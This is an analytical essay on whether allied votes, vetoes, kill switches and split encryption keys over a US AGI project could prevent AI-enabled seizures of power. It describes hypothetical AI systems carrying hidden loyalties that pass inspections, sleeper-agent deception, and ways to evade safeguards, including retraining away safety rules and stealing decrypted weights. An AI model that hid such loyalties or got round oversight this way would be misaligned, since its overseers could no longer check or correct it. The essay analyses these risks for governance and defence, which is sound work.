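# Allied participation as a safeguard against power concentration within the United States

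## The danger, and what allied participation would mean

Allied participation means giving friendly governments formal rights in a US-led effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), ranging from receiving information to holding a veto. Allies might want these rights for trade or for their own security. Some writers want allies to have them as a way to stop an American president, official or company head from using AGI to take power within the United States. Critics reply that allies have too little leverage, meaning the ability to impose consequences that change what another government does. They also expect capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the party it should be checking.

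AGI has no agreed definition. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, defines it in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A program that only writes software better than most programmers would not qualify. This high bar matters because an AI that can replace nearly any worker can also replace soldiers and civil servants.

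Power concentration occurs when control over a state, or over its decisive capabilities, passes to one person or a small group that others can no longer check. The most extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power and relies on advanced AI in place of human supporters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes how this could happen. It counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Mature democracies have largely avoided coups because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. The paper's concern is that AI would make the soldiers' loyalty irrelevant.

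### Three risk factors

The first risk factor is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Even a dictator today needs troops, clerks and engineers, and any of them may refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. A leader who replaces them with obedient AI systems no longer faces that risk. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Forethought imagines an army that buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a crisis. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which should prevail when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. Writing a better rule is hard, because presidents have legitimate authority over armed forces, and in a constitutional crisis the relevant authorities may disagree about what the law requires. In civilian offices, cheap AI labour would let a government use legal powers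 that it now lacks the staff to use, for instance by prosecuting its opponents selectively, with no officials who might object.

The second is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone else. Forethought thinks a company executive is the most likely beneficiary. In its scenario, the executive replaces human researchers with AI systems that obey him and orders them to build the next generation of models with a hidden loyalty to him. Each generation passes the loyalty to its successor, and eventually the armed forces buy a system descended from this line. Their inspectors may test it thoroughly and still find nothing, because the tampering happened long before the sale and the system can try to pass the tests.

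The evidence for this second danger is weaker than the description suggests. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But in April 2025 the authors conceded that such deception was basic and easy to discover, that creating it took a lot of technical work, and that detection methods would improve. Their case therefore depends on the forecast that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit and that automation will remove the colleagues who might have noticed something odd.

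The third risk factor is exclusive access, in which a few people gain sole use of AI systems that surpass human experts at designing weapons, breaking into computers, planning strategy or persuading the public. This could happen even without AI in the army or the civil service. Forethought expects fewer organisations to remain at the frontier as costs rise and whoever first automates AI research gains a head start. Access would also narrow inside those organisations, as security rules shut out most of the staff while a chief executive or senior official demands an exemption. The people who still had access could hack into military robots or build an armed force in secret. They could also use the best political advice in the world to win elections, then dismantle the checks on their power by apparently legal means.

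A mild form of restricted access already exists. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that in April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Sharing a model with 50 organisations is very different from reserving it for a small group seeking power, and Forethought itself recommends that people who secure critical systems get powerful cyber tools first, but in this case a private company chose who got access.

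The factors reinforce one another. An executive with sole access to the best AI researchers can give AI systems a loyalty that nobody else can find, and a president with a superhuman adviser can ask it how to get obedient systems into the armed forces. All of this assumes AI much more capable than any that existed when the authors wrote.

### Why a centralised project matters

A centralised project is a single state-run or state-backed effort that develops the most capable AI in a country. A US congressional commission has called for one modelled on the Manhattan Project. Forethought gives several reasons to think that such a project would make a coup easier. There would be no equally skilled rival to audit its models for secret loyalties, or to monitor them in use with its own systems. Without having to compete for customers, the project would have less reason to share its best capabilities.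 And if the whole government relied on one supplier, a single hidden flaw or loyalty would affect every agency and weapon.

The authors acknowledge that centralisation also has advantages. It could slow the race between developers, free up money for safety work and make it harder for spies to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let whoever holds them run it. They advise avoiding centralisation unless other dangers require it. If it happens anyway, they want several branches of government, "and ideally" allied nations, to oversee the project.

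In the 2025 argument, allied participation is thus a desirable extra. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mention the Quebec Agreement, a wartime pact between the United States and Britain on the atomic bomb, as a model for sharing decisions between countries, but offer no design. The Forethought note of January 2026 offers a design for a project that several democracies, including the United States, would jointly sponsor and oversee, partly to prevent the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Its author calls the note work in progress and expects to be wrong on many of the specifics.

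### A president and a company head

Allies stand in very different positions towards the two kinds of people who might attempt a seizure of power.

A company head trying to seize power would have no lawful army, so he would have to rely on concealment, and his best chance would be to hide what his models can do or whom they serve. If the federal government found out, it would have every reason to stop him, and it has the police and troops to do so. An ally that spots the danger therefore only needs to convince the right official in Washington. The ally may also have some authority over the company itself, if the company sells its products or runs data centres on the ally's territory.

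A president starts with lawful command of the armed forces and a great deal of control over what the government keeps secret. An ally that objects to his conduct is objecting to the government that granted its rights and can send its inspectors home. The ally may also depend on that government for its defence. A confidential warning to the White House would reach the person who caused the alarm, so the ally would have to turn to the domestic checks on power, which include Congress, the courts, the states, the armed forces and the press. It would be doing so as a foreign government in an American dispute. If the threat came from other officials, the ally's difficulty would depend on whether the president supported or opposed them.

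A centralised project makes the two cases harder to distinguish. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the government appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run its single AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him, and has them build a secret loyalty to himself into every later model. Then he surrounds the White House with robots. Reeves holds public office but behaves like the rogue executive, and the president is his victim. An ally that caught him early could have warned the president directly, but if the two men had been partners, it would have faced the harder problem.

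### Forms of participation, from weakest to strongest

The table lists the rights an ally could receive and what each might prevent. A foreign overseer here means a person or body that an allied government appoints to inspect, approve or block what an American project does.

| Form | What the ally receives | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Reports on what the models can do, which rules they follow and who is using them | A leader hiding a leap in capability from every outsider |
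| Being consulted | A hearing before major decisions | A rash step that its authors would drop once they heard the objection |
| Testing models | Access for its own experts to the models, and ideally to training data and code | The use of a system in which the experts find a secret loyalty, if someone with authority acts on the finding |
| Voting | A share of the votes on the project's board | A step for which the American side cannot assemble a majority alone |
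| Vetoing | The right to refuse consent to certain decisions | Any decision on the agreed list, while the American side honours the agreement |
| Physical control | A means of shutting down data centres, or part of the key to the model weights | Use of the model by a leader who has torn up the agreement, unless he has a complete copy elsewhere |

Under the Forethought proposal of 2026, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and a simple majority would settle most questions. The allies could not outvote the United States on those questions even if they all voted together. Only major decisions, such as releasing model weights or changing the fundamental rules that a model follows, would require a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, the states that set up the project and hold special voting rights in it. Several allies acting together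 could block the United States on those decisions.

Physical control is a different sort of right because it does not depend on the American side keeping its word. The same proposal would give the leaders of every founding member access to a kill switch that could shut down a data centre or a model. If engineers can make it work, the proposal would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding members, so that nobody could run the model until two-thirds of the members agreed. The stated purpose of both measures is to guard against the American government taking over the data centres once AGI exists.

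Strong rights can fail if allies lack weaker ones, such as the right to information. A government cannot veto military uses of a model if nobody tells it about them, and a kill switch is useful only if the government knows when to use it. The rights allies need also depend on whom they are trying to restrain. Good information and competent testing might be enough to restrain a company head, because Washington can act on what allies find. If a president were abusing power, the same rights would keep allies informed but give them no direct way to stop the abuses.

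### Who controls frontier AI in late 2026

Private companies build the most capable American models, and the federal government has intervened case by case, with growing force, rather than merging their work into a centralised project. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. According to Harris and Cho, the dispute concerned two uses that Anthropic wanted to exclude, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Both would help anyone who wanted to hold power without consent. Courts have since struck down one of the two legal designations and upheld the other. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models for 18 days.

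By July the government was choosing who could use new models, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases by private companies. Both statements can be true, because the government could choose who gets access to a model without approving its release. If CNBC's sources are right, a decision that Anthropic made for itself in April passed to the executive branch within months, without a new statute.

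The arrangements made in the autumn are voluntary. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed an accord with Trump on outside reviews and internal controls. The accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, and its first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for reviews by independent board committees by 31 January 2027,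 according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

These measures deal mainly with misbehaving models and careless companies. The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. Bracewell LLP's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the kinds of misuse the task force is meant to guard against, which are misuse by foreign states, by criminal organisations, and by individuals or companies that break the law. The list does not include misuse by the president. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that binding legislation would still have to survive a presidential veto, even after the Democrats' large gains in the November elections.

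No allied government is publicly known to hold a vote or a veto over any of this. The four leaders of the president's task force are all American officials, and the accord is between American companies and the White House. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, which puts Britain on the third rung of the ladder. Elsewhere the discussion is about access. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has criticised the administration for withholding Anthropic's Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that she wants Australia to have priority access to the best American tools. That would make Australia a favoured customer but give it no right to inspect or block what Americans do with the same models.

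## The case for giving allies a vote or a veto

Researchers at Forethought have made the fullest case for going further and giving allies a say over what an American AGI project does. Their papers, taken together, contain an argument with four premises:

1. If the United States merges its AI developers into one project, many existing restraints on misuse disappear.
2. Foreign governments have reason to fear domination by whoever controls that project.
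3. Foreign leaders do not depend on the American leader for their office.
4. Foreign governments that join the project will therefore demand checks on whoever runs it, and will use them.

If all four hold, an allied vote or veto puts back some of the restraint that centralisation removes.

Davidson and Hadshar defend the claim about lost restraints in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expect a merger to remove rivals that could expose wrongdoing and to pull AI development closer to the government. The president and the rest of the government have limited attention, so they can work more closely with one project than with five. The project would gain the government's resources and lose much of its independence. Congress could write checks into the project's rules, but Davidson and Hadshar consider such rules less robust than competition. A company with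 rivals would lose customers if it kept its best systems to itself, but a monopoly could drop a rule requiring it to share them without losing customers.

The fear of domination rests on a forecast. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) expect the governing board of the project that builds the first AGI to decide which rules it follows. If the AGI then improved itself fast enough, the project could raise an army, disarm every other country and stop anyone else from catching up. The board would in effect be a world government. They call this speculative but think that nobody can yet rule it out. If a private company ran the project, its government could monitor it and take it over, but a government project has no such authority above it, so the main outside check would have to come from other governments.

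An ally that worries about American power abroad also has a stake in American democracy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in Forethought's paper on coups that whoever seized power in the leading AI country might go on to control the rest of the world. Without that risk, the ally might care little about how a president treats Americans.

Unlike many of the Americans who might object, allied leaders hold office independently of the US president. A president can dismiss a cabinet secretary and damage the career of a legislator in his own party, but he cannot remove the prime minister of Japan. MacAskill and Hadshar rely on something like this when they write that if one government becomes more authoritarian, "the others can oppose this", though they do not defend the point at length. However, an allied leader whom the president cannot remove may still depend on American troops and computing.

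An ally negotiates for its rights when the project begins, while Washington wants its money, chips and researchers. It may need to use those rights years later, against a government that no longer needs any of these things. Forethought offers two reasons to think that safeguards would still have some effect. A leader who cancels a shared right takes it away from other powerful actors, who may resist. And many people who would seize power if they had the chance would not work for years to create one, so a check that a determined leader could break may still stop an opportunist.

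### Why a coalition might stay democratic

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. Each member fears that the others will disempower it, so the members will probably insist on checks and balances. Few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want that than a leader picked at random.

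Mutual fear is a good reason to expect checks on who controls the project, but a weaker reason to expect protection for Americans. A president could respect every ally's share of the project while using its models to prosecute his opponents at home, and no ally would have lost anything yet. An allied government that thinks ahead may see that a president without domestic opposition will be harder to hold to his promises, but a government facing an election next year may decide to wait. Allies are therefore more likely to resist a sudden seizure of the data centres than a slow erosion of rights within the United States.

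The claim about the median leader follows partly from arithmetic. In a group of nine, the median leader wants autocracy only if at least five of the nine do. MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate a similar idea with what they call a very simplified model, in which any one democratic leader has, say, a 20 per cent chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If n leaders would have to cooperate to do it, the chance that all of them are willing is 0.2ⁿ. The risk is 20 per cent with one leader and 0.16 per cent with four.

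How much the median leader matters depends on the voting rule. Under MacAskill's plan, the American majority would decide ordinary questions regardless of what the median leader wanted. Major decisions would need the agreement of at least six of the nine proposed founding members. If the nine leaders were ranked from most to least willing to help an autocrat, the autocrat would need the support of the sixth, while the median is the fifth. The voting rule therefore gives more protection on major decisions than the median argument suggests, but none on ordinary ones.

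### If allied leaders share the American leader's aims

Multiplying 20 per cent by itself assumes that one leader's ambitions are independent of another's, but democracies may not fail independently. A commenter on MacAskill and Hadshar's note, posting as Ebenezer Dukakis, observed that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home. If the same movement won elections in several member countries, the coalition could fail in all of them at once.

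A rough calculation shows that the safety of the coalition depends less on how rare would-be autocrats are than on whether they tend to come to power together. Suppose the American leader wants autocratic power and needs five of the eight other founding members to approve a major decision. If each allied leader independently has a 20 per cent chance of sharing his aims, he finds five or more willing partners about 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose instead that authoritarian politics comes in waves, so that 60 per cent of democratic leaders want autocracy in one period out of five and only 10 per cent do in the other four. The average is still 20 per cent, but a wave is more likely to be under way when an aspiring autocrat is in the White House, so his chance of finding five partners rises to about 36 per cent. These inputs are invented, and different ones would give a different answer.

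MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31 per cent, which is still enough to help such a leader win an election. The president of South Korea, one of the proposed founding members, declared martial law in December 2024. The legislature voted the decree down within hours, which showed that a country's own institutions can stop a leader before any foreign government has to act.

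An allied leader who shares the American president's aims would not always help him. If he wants to dominate the project himself, he is a rival who fears Washington and still has a reason to block it. If he mainly wants unchecked power at home, he can make a deal in which he approves the president's request for models that put presidential orders above the law, and in return gets models that obey him in the same way. AI suits such a bargain because several governments can run copies of the same system. The vote would then do harm, because each leader could tell his own public that a group of democracies had approved the change.

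Under the six-of-nine rule, a president with the support of four allies would still be one vote short. The danger is a broad shift among member governments toward supporting the president. This could happen long after the treaty is signed, because the leaders who vote will often not be the ones who negotiated it.

### What the 2025 paper asks of allies

Forethought's paper on coups contains several recommendations that involve other countries. They bear on different parts of the danger, as the table sets out.

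| Recommendation | Main risk factor addressed | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Share decisions between countries by formal agreement | AI workforce loyal to one leader | He could not rewrite the models' rules or deploy them on his own authority |
| Support frontier AI and chip supply chains in several countries | Exclusive access | Other governments would have capable systems of their own |
| Share strategic capabilities with trusted foreign governments | Exclusive access | A leader would not be alone in having superhuman political advice |
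| Have allies help oversee a centralised project | Secret loyalty | Experts outside the American chain of command could look for tampering |

Supporting AI development abroad would also help detect secret loyalties, because auditors from a country with its own advanced systems would know better what to look for. Allied overseers could also identify models that openly favour the head of state, provided they can read the full rules the developers used to train the models.

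The recommendation on strategic capabilities is the most specific. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that AI able to plan campaigns, forecast events and persuade people should normally be open to the public. If that would be too dangerous, they want trusted outsiders to have the same level of access as the head of state and the project's executives. These outsiders could include auditors, journalists, legislators from several parties and officials of trusted foreign governments. Outsiders who cannot use a capability should at least be able to monitor its use through saved logs.

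Access to strategic advice would help an ally understand what a president was doing, but it would not give the ally any means of stopping a robot army. The paper recommends sharing military capabilities only narrowly, with oversight by several government bodies, and restricting powerful hacking tools at first. These are sensible precautions against theft and misuse, but they mean that allies would have the least access to the capabilities most useful in a violent coup.

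The paper also gives allies lower priority in its advice on sharing information. When developers cannot publish facts about their models, Forethought considers it essential that employees, executive officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies receive them, while allied countries are among those who should be told "where possible". Likewise, the paper treats allied oversight of a centralised project as only an ideal addition to oversight by legislative committees and courts. Supporters of an allied veto can fairly cite the paper for the idea that foreign oversight would help, but not for the idea that it could replace American institutions.

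### Where the idea came from

Earlier proposals for joint AI development had various purposes, and only some were meant to restrain a member government. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came closest. It proposed a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in several democracies, under a common umbrella organisation. The laboratories would build defensive AI against "rogue" systems, meaning powerful AIs that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a human intended it. But Bengio also worried that one democracy might control the most advanced AI and then collapse politically. If that happened, the other members would have comparable AI and could maintain a balance.

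Bengio also warned that governments might use AI to dominate their domestic political opponents, and he wanted the democracies to negotiate funding together so that they could rule this out. He did not single out Washington, but the rule would bind it like any other member. He also wanted to forbid the laboratories from seeking military or economic dominance, because that would feed an arms race. His summary, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, makes avoiding a single point of failure central to the plan. Unlike a veto held through a seat on an American board, this safeguard would leave an ally with AI from its own laboratory even if the Americans ignored its refusal to consent.

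A month later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ calculations and make cloud companies enforce it. The three authors wanted both China and the United States to take part, and named Singapore as a possible site because of its strong ties with both. They were concerned about human extinction and about a handful of American companies developing AGI without control. *Taking control* (2023) promoted the same consortium as a means of democratic oversight and an alternative to a race between corporations.

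The consortium would have restrained Washington as a side effect, since a president could not easily commandeer a facility in Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed it to end the race rather than win it, and they set aside whether a worldwide ban was politically feasible. Their plan would also have put all the most advanced AI in one institution, the kind of concentration that Bengio's network was meant to avoid.

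In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI company, described a democratic coalition whose main purpose was to win the AGI race against authoritarian powers. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. Allies would contribute scientists and chips, while the huge new data centres would be built in the United States. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later checked the essay against events and found it more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

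Aschenbrenner worried about a coup, but he expected it to come from a company. He thought the head of a private laboratory with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and he trusted American institutions to control a state project. He argued that safeguards such as courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders had restrained the armed forces for a very long time. Here he and Forethought disagree directly. If AI replaces the people who would carry out an illegal order, a general's refusal protects nobody unless the AI systems refuse too. Allied oversight looks more valuable to someone who expects that replacement.

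MacAskill's 2026 plan lists both protection against an AI-enabled dictatorship and a larger lead over competitors among the advantages of an international project over a purely American one. Members could gain that lead by pooling their resources, and he would use part of it to slow down at dangerous moments. The idea of democracies uniting to restrain the United States has also appeared outside AI. In *A Strategy For Democratic Survival*, Phillips O'Brien (2025) introduced an essay urging the world's democracies to cooperate and "Constrain Washington", but his complaint was that America was abandoning its allies for dictatorships.

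### The supporters' own doubts

MacAskill holds his view tentatively. He worries mainly that this would be an unusual way to govern AGI, that a coalition might decide more slowly and make worse decisions, and that the project might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. Delay could let a competitor catch up, and poor decisions could do even more harm if they led the project to lose control of its AI. Each additional government would also give spies another place to look for the model weights.

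To limit bureaucracy, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving allies influence over only a small number of decisions, while the United States runs the project from day to day. It argues that this would capture most of the benefits. The limit makes the plan easier for Washington to accept and quicker to operate, but it also leaves a president free to act on anything the agreed list of decisions doesn't cover. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on whether the drafters foresee how a president might abuse the system.

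The doubt about concentration is harder to answer, because MacAskill wants the members to ban frontier training outside the project, which would give the project a monopoly. In 2024, Davidson and Hadshar thought that a single Western project was probably a bad idea on balance because it would concentrate power, although they were very uncertain. They had seen no plan for checks and balances that seemed nearly strong enough. They also asked what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it became hugely powerful, and the same question applies to a formal allied veto.

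MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that government control might increase the concentration of power, since governments face fewer checks than companies do. The case for allied participation is therefore much stronger when the alternative is a purely American government project than when it is several companies under effective regulation. Because private companies still build the leading American models, adopting MacAskill's plan now would mean creating a monopoly first and then relying on allies to restrain it.

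## How an allied veto would be built: the Intelsat for AGI proposal

MacAskill took his rules for restraining that monopoly from Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI".

### Members and shares

MacAskill suggests nine founding members. Five are the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, including the United States. He adds the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because the chip industry depends on them, which gives their governments some hard power over AI. He leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, hoping that China would then agree to join as an ordinary member. Ideally, the allies would form a coalition first and then negotiate with Washington together.

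Members would pay for the project by buying equity, and each country's votes would match its shareholding. In the version Forethought published, the United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train their own frontier models. Half of this would be shared equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other governments and to companies. Companies would receive a share of the profits but no votes, and only countries that had supplied more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board.

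MacAskill leaves open how the eight allies would divide their 15 per cent. Equal shares would give each about 1.9 per cent. If they divided it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall far below 1 per cent and lose its seat on the board, although it would still count as one of the nine founders.

### Which decisions need allied consent

Allied consent would matter only for major decisions, which need two-thirds of both the votes and the founding members. The draft treaty MacAskill attached to his note lists nine kinds, including choosing the company that builds the AGI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, giving a private company the commercial rights, and enforcing or amending the treaty.

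Setting limits on the rules that the models follow is also a major decision, and the one most relevant to a seizure of power. In the draft, these limits are meant to prevent an AI "from being loyal to any single country or any single person". A president who wanted models that put his orders above the law would need the allies' consent to change the limits, or would have to hide the training from them.

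He would still have ways around the list. Deploying a model presumably means giving it to users, so the people running the project could use an unreleased model themselves for months, for political advice or to design its successor, without asking the board. The draft also doesn't say who decides whether a question is major. If the board decides that by ordinary majority, the Americans control the outcome.

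Enforcement is another weak point. It requires two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would have more than half, so it could block any attempt to enforce the treaty against itself. Allies could refuse consent to a new step, but they could not vote to make the United States stop something it was already doing.

### Counting the votes

If every share carries a vote, the United States needs 14.7 percentage points beyond its own 52 to reach two-thirds. The other founders' 15 points would be just enough. Countries that had bought the 23 per cent could also supply the votes, and a proposal would then pass with 75 per cent even if all eight allied founders voted against it.

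The United States can meet the threshold more easily when some shares carry no vote. If companies buy the whole 23 per cent, only 77 points carry votes, and the American 52 make up 67.5 per cent of them. The United States can pass the threshold alone once companies own at least 22 of the 23 points. It can also do so at the start, before anyone has bought these shares, unless unsold shares count towards the total. The board would choose a developer and agree the first limits on the models' rules during this early period. Countries in good standing might not vote either, since their shares would be a gift and few would have invested enough to earn a seat.

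| Shares that carry votes | American share of the votes | Extra points needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | None |

In every row, the United States could reach two-thirds without any allied founder's vote. The allies' veto comes from a separate condition that six of the nine founders must agree, which lets any four allies block the United States. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could do so without help from the Five Eyes. The Five Eyes would be one founder short of the six needed to pass a major decision on their own.

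### The condition missing from the draft treaty

The draft treaty omits the founders' condition and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill introduces the draft as a more detailed version of the same proposal, but only the treaty, not the note that explains it, would bind governments.

Under the current draft, a president could get a loyal AI without breaking any rule. Once companies had bought nearly all the shares for sale, the American representative could amend the treaty alone and remove the limits on the AI's loyalty. The draft invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to become members, and most companies of that size are American, so a president might well be able to persuade enough of them to buy shares.

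The draft also leaves out the kill switches and the division of the model weights. It keeps the rule that half the computing power must be on American territory and half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is itself a founding member, so as written both halves could be on American territory, and the wording needs to be changed.

### American control of the original Intelsat

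Intelsat's founding rules required the United States to win allied support for fourteen kinds of important decision. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, based on its large share of international telephone traffic, and a guarantee that it would never fall below 50.5 per cent. The fourteen kinds of decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so some European governments had to agree as well. Because the 12.5 points came on top of the American votes, a larger American share would not have removed the need for allies. The same formula in an AGI treaty would stop the United States from acting alone, although countries that bought shares later could supply the extra votes instead of the founding allies.

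The European veto at Intelsat could expire on decisions about budgets, contracts, launches and satellites. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, these decisions needed only 8.5 percentage points of the vote beyond the US share. The United States could therefore wait out the 60 days and overrule the Europeans if Canada, Australia and Japan all supported it. MacAskill's plan has no time limit, so four allies could block a major decision indefinitely.

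Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously, so it is hard to tell from the votes whether allies could have stopped something the United States strongly wanted. Intelsat also never faced the danger that concerns MacAskill. It carried civilian communications, and armed forces set up separate satellite systems for their secret traffic. If the AGI board refused a president, he or she might likewise turn to a military model outside the project. The draft treaty forbids members to train models using more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's approval, but in the United States the president's own administration would have to enforce that ban.

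American control of Intelsat shrank over time. The 1964 agreement was interim, and the United States promised to renegotiate it in return for favourable terms. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent and ended management by COMSAT, an American company, after a transition lasting until 1979. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and undersea cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

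All parties in 1964 expected the American technical lead to narrow, which would strengthen the Europeans in the second round of talks. MacAskill's draft is also interim, and members would have to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But AGI may well widen the American lead, and Forethought accepts that a country whose dominance is growing may be less willing to give up influence later. Votes would then protect the allies only as long as an American government chose to respect them. MacAskill designed the physical safeguards for that situation.

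### Half the computers abroad

The project would place half its data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. A president who sent troops into every US centre would get only half the machines. That would slow the training of a new model and limit how many copies of the existing one he could run. But running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so he would probably have enough to use the model he had seized.

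Spreading the machines across countries is hard to combine with the very strong security that MacAskill also wants. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out how to prevent the theft of a model's weights, confines each group of computers that can read the weights to one facility. It allows no direct network connection between these groups, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted storage devices. How to train one model across several sites under these rules is an open question, so the project might well train each model in a single place. If that place is in the United States, the complete weights of every new model will be there before anyone can divide them among the founders.

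### Splitting the key to the weights

A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests dividing the encrypted weights among the founders using a method called Shamir's secret sharing. The simplest way to use it would be to encrypt the weights with a short digital key and divide the key among the founders.

Suppose any two of three people should be able to recover a secret number. Someone marks the number on the vertical axis of a graph, draws a line through it at a random slope, and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two people can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One person alone learns nothing about the number, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

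Requiring six people instead of two takes a curve with more bends. As *FLSSM* (2025) sets out, the general formula is a polynomial in which the secret s is the value at zero and the other coefficients are random. For six founders out of nine it would be

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

and each founder would hold one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore s, while five leave every value of s possible. Working systems use the remainders after division by a large prime number, which keeps five shares from giving away even a hint.

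This mathematics dates from 1979 and is dependable. Engineers are already adapting it to ordinary commercial problems. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026), for example, uses it to let the plants in an industrial network add up their private figures without revealing them to one another. For an AGI project, the difficulty begins after six founders have agreed and someone reassembles the key.

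### A working copy on American soil

A computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that this exposes the weights to theft and that only special hardware can prevent it. This hardware, called a trusted execution environment, is a sealed area of a processor whose contents the computer's operator cannot read. It can also send a signed report of the software it has loaded. The founders could release the decryption key only to a machine whose report showed that it was running the approved model in the approved way.

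This technology is improving quickly. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the technology's main limitation as the inability of Nvidia's version to cover several AI chips working together. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a newer generation that protects the weights in the chips' memory and on the connections between chips, which makes it much more useful for running large models.

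However, these environments are not designed to protect against an attacker with physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that manufacturers gave up resistance to physical attack for speed, and describes an attack that taps the wires to a computer's memory. Users therefore have to trust whoever guards the building. If a president broke the treaty, the guards at an American data centre would work for the person the allies are trying to restrain. Gekker and colleagues also doubt that current environments could withstand highly capable states, and think that a sealed module built to protect weights from such attackers is probably several years away.

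Another approach would never decrypt the weights. In *HE-OFT* (2026), several parties calculate with data that stays encrypted under a key none of them holds alone. If the founders could run AGI this way, the Americans would never have a complete unencrypted copy. But each multiplication uses up part of a limited allowance that, in this scheme, every party must help renew, so one ally could stall the model by failing to respond. Calculating on encrypted data is also far slower than ordinary computation, and the paper uses it only to adjust an existing model, a much smaller job than running a frontier system for a whole government.

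If a president obtains a usable copy of the model, the allies cannot lock it again by withholding their shares of the key. His engineers could also change it. Gekker and colleagues note that retraining a model on relatively few examples can remove its safeguards and leave its abilities intact. A small team with the weights could therefore train away a rule against loyalty to one person, even if six governments had been needed to adopt that rule.

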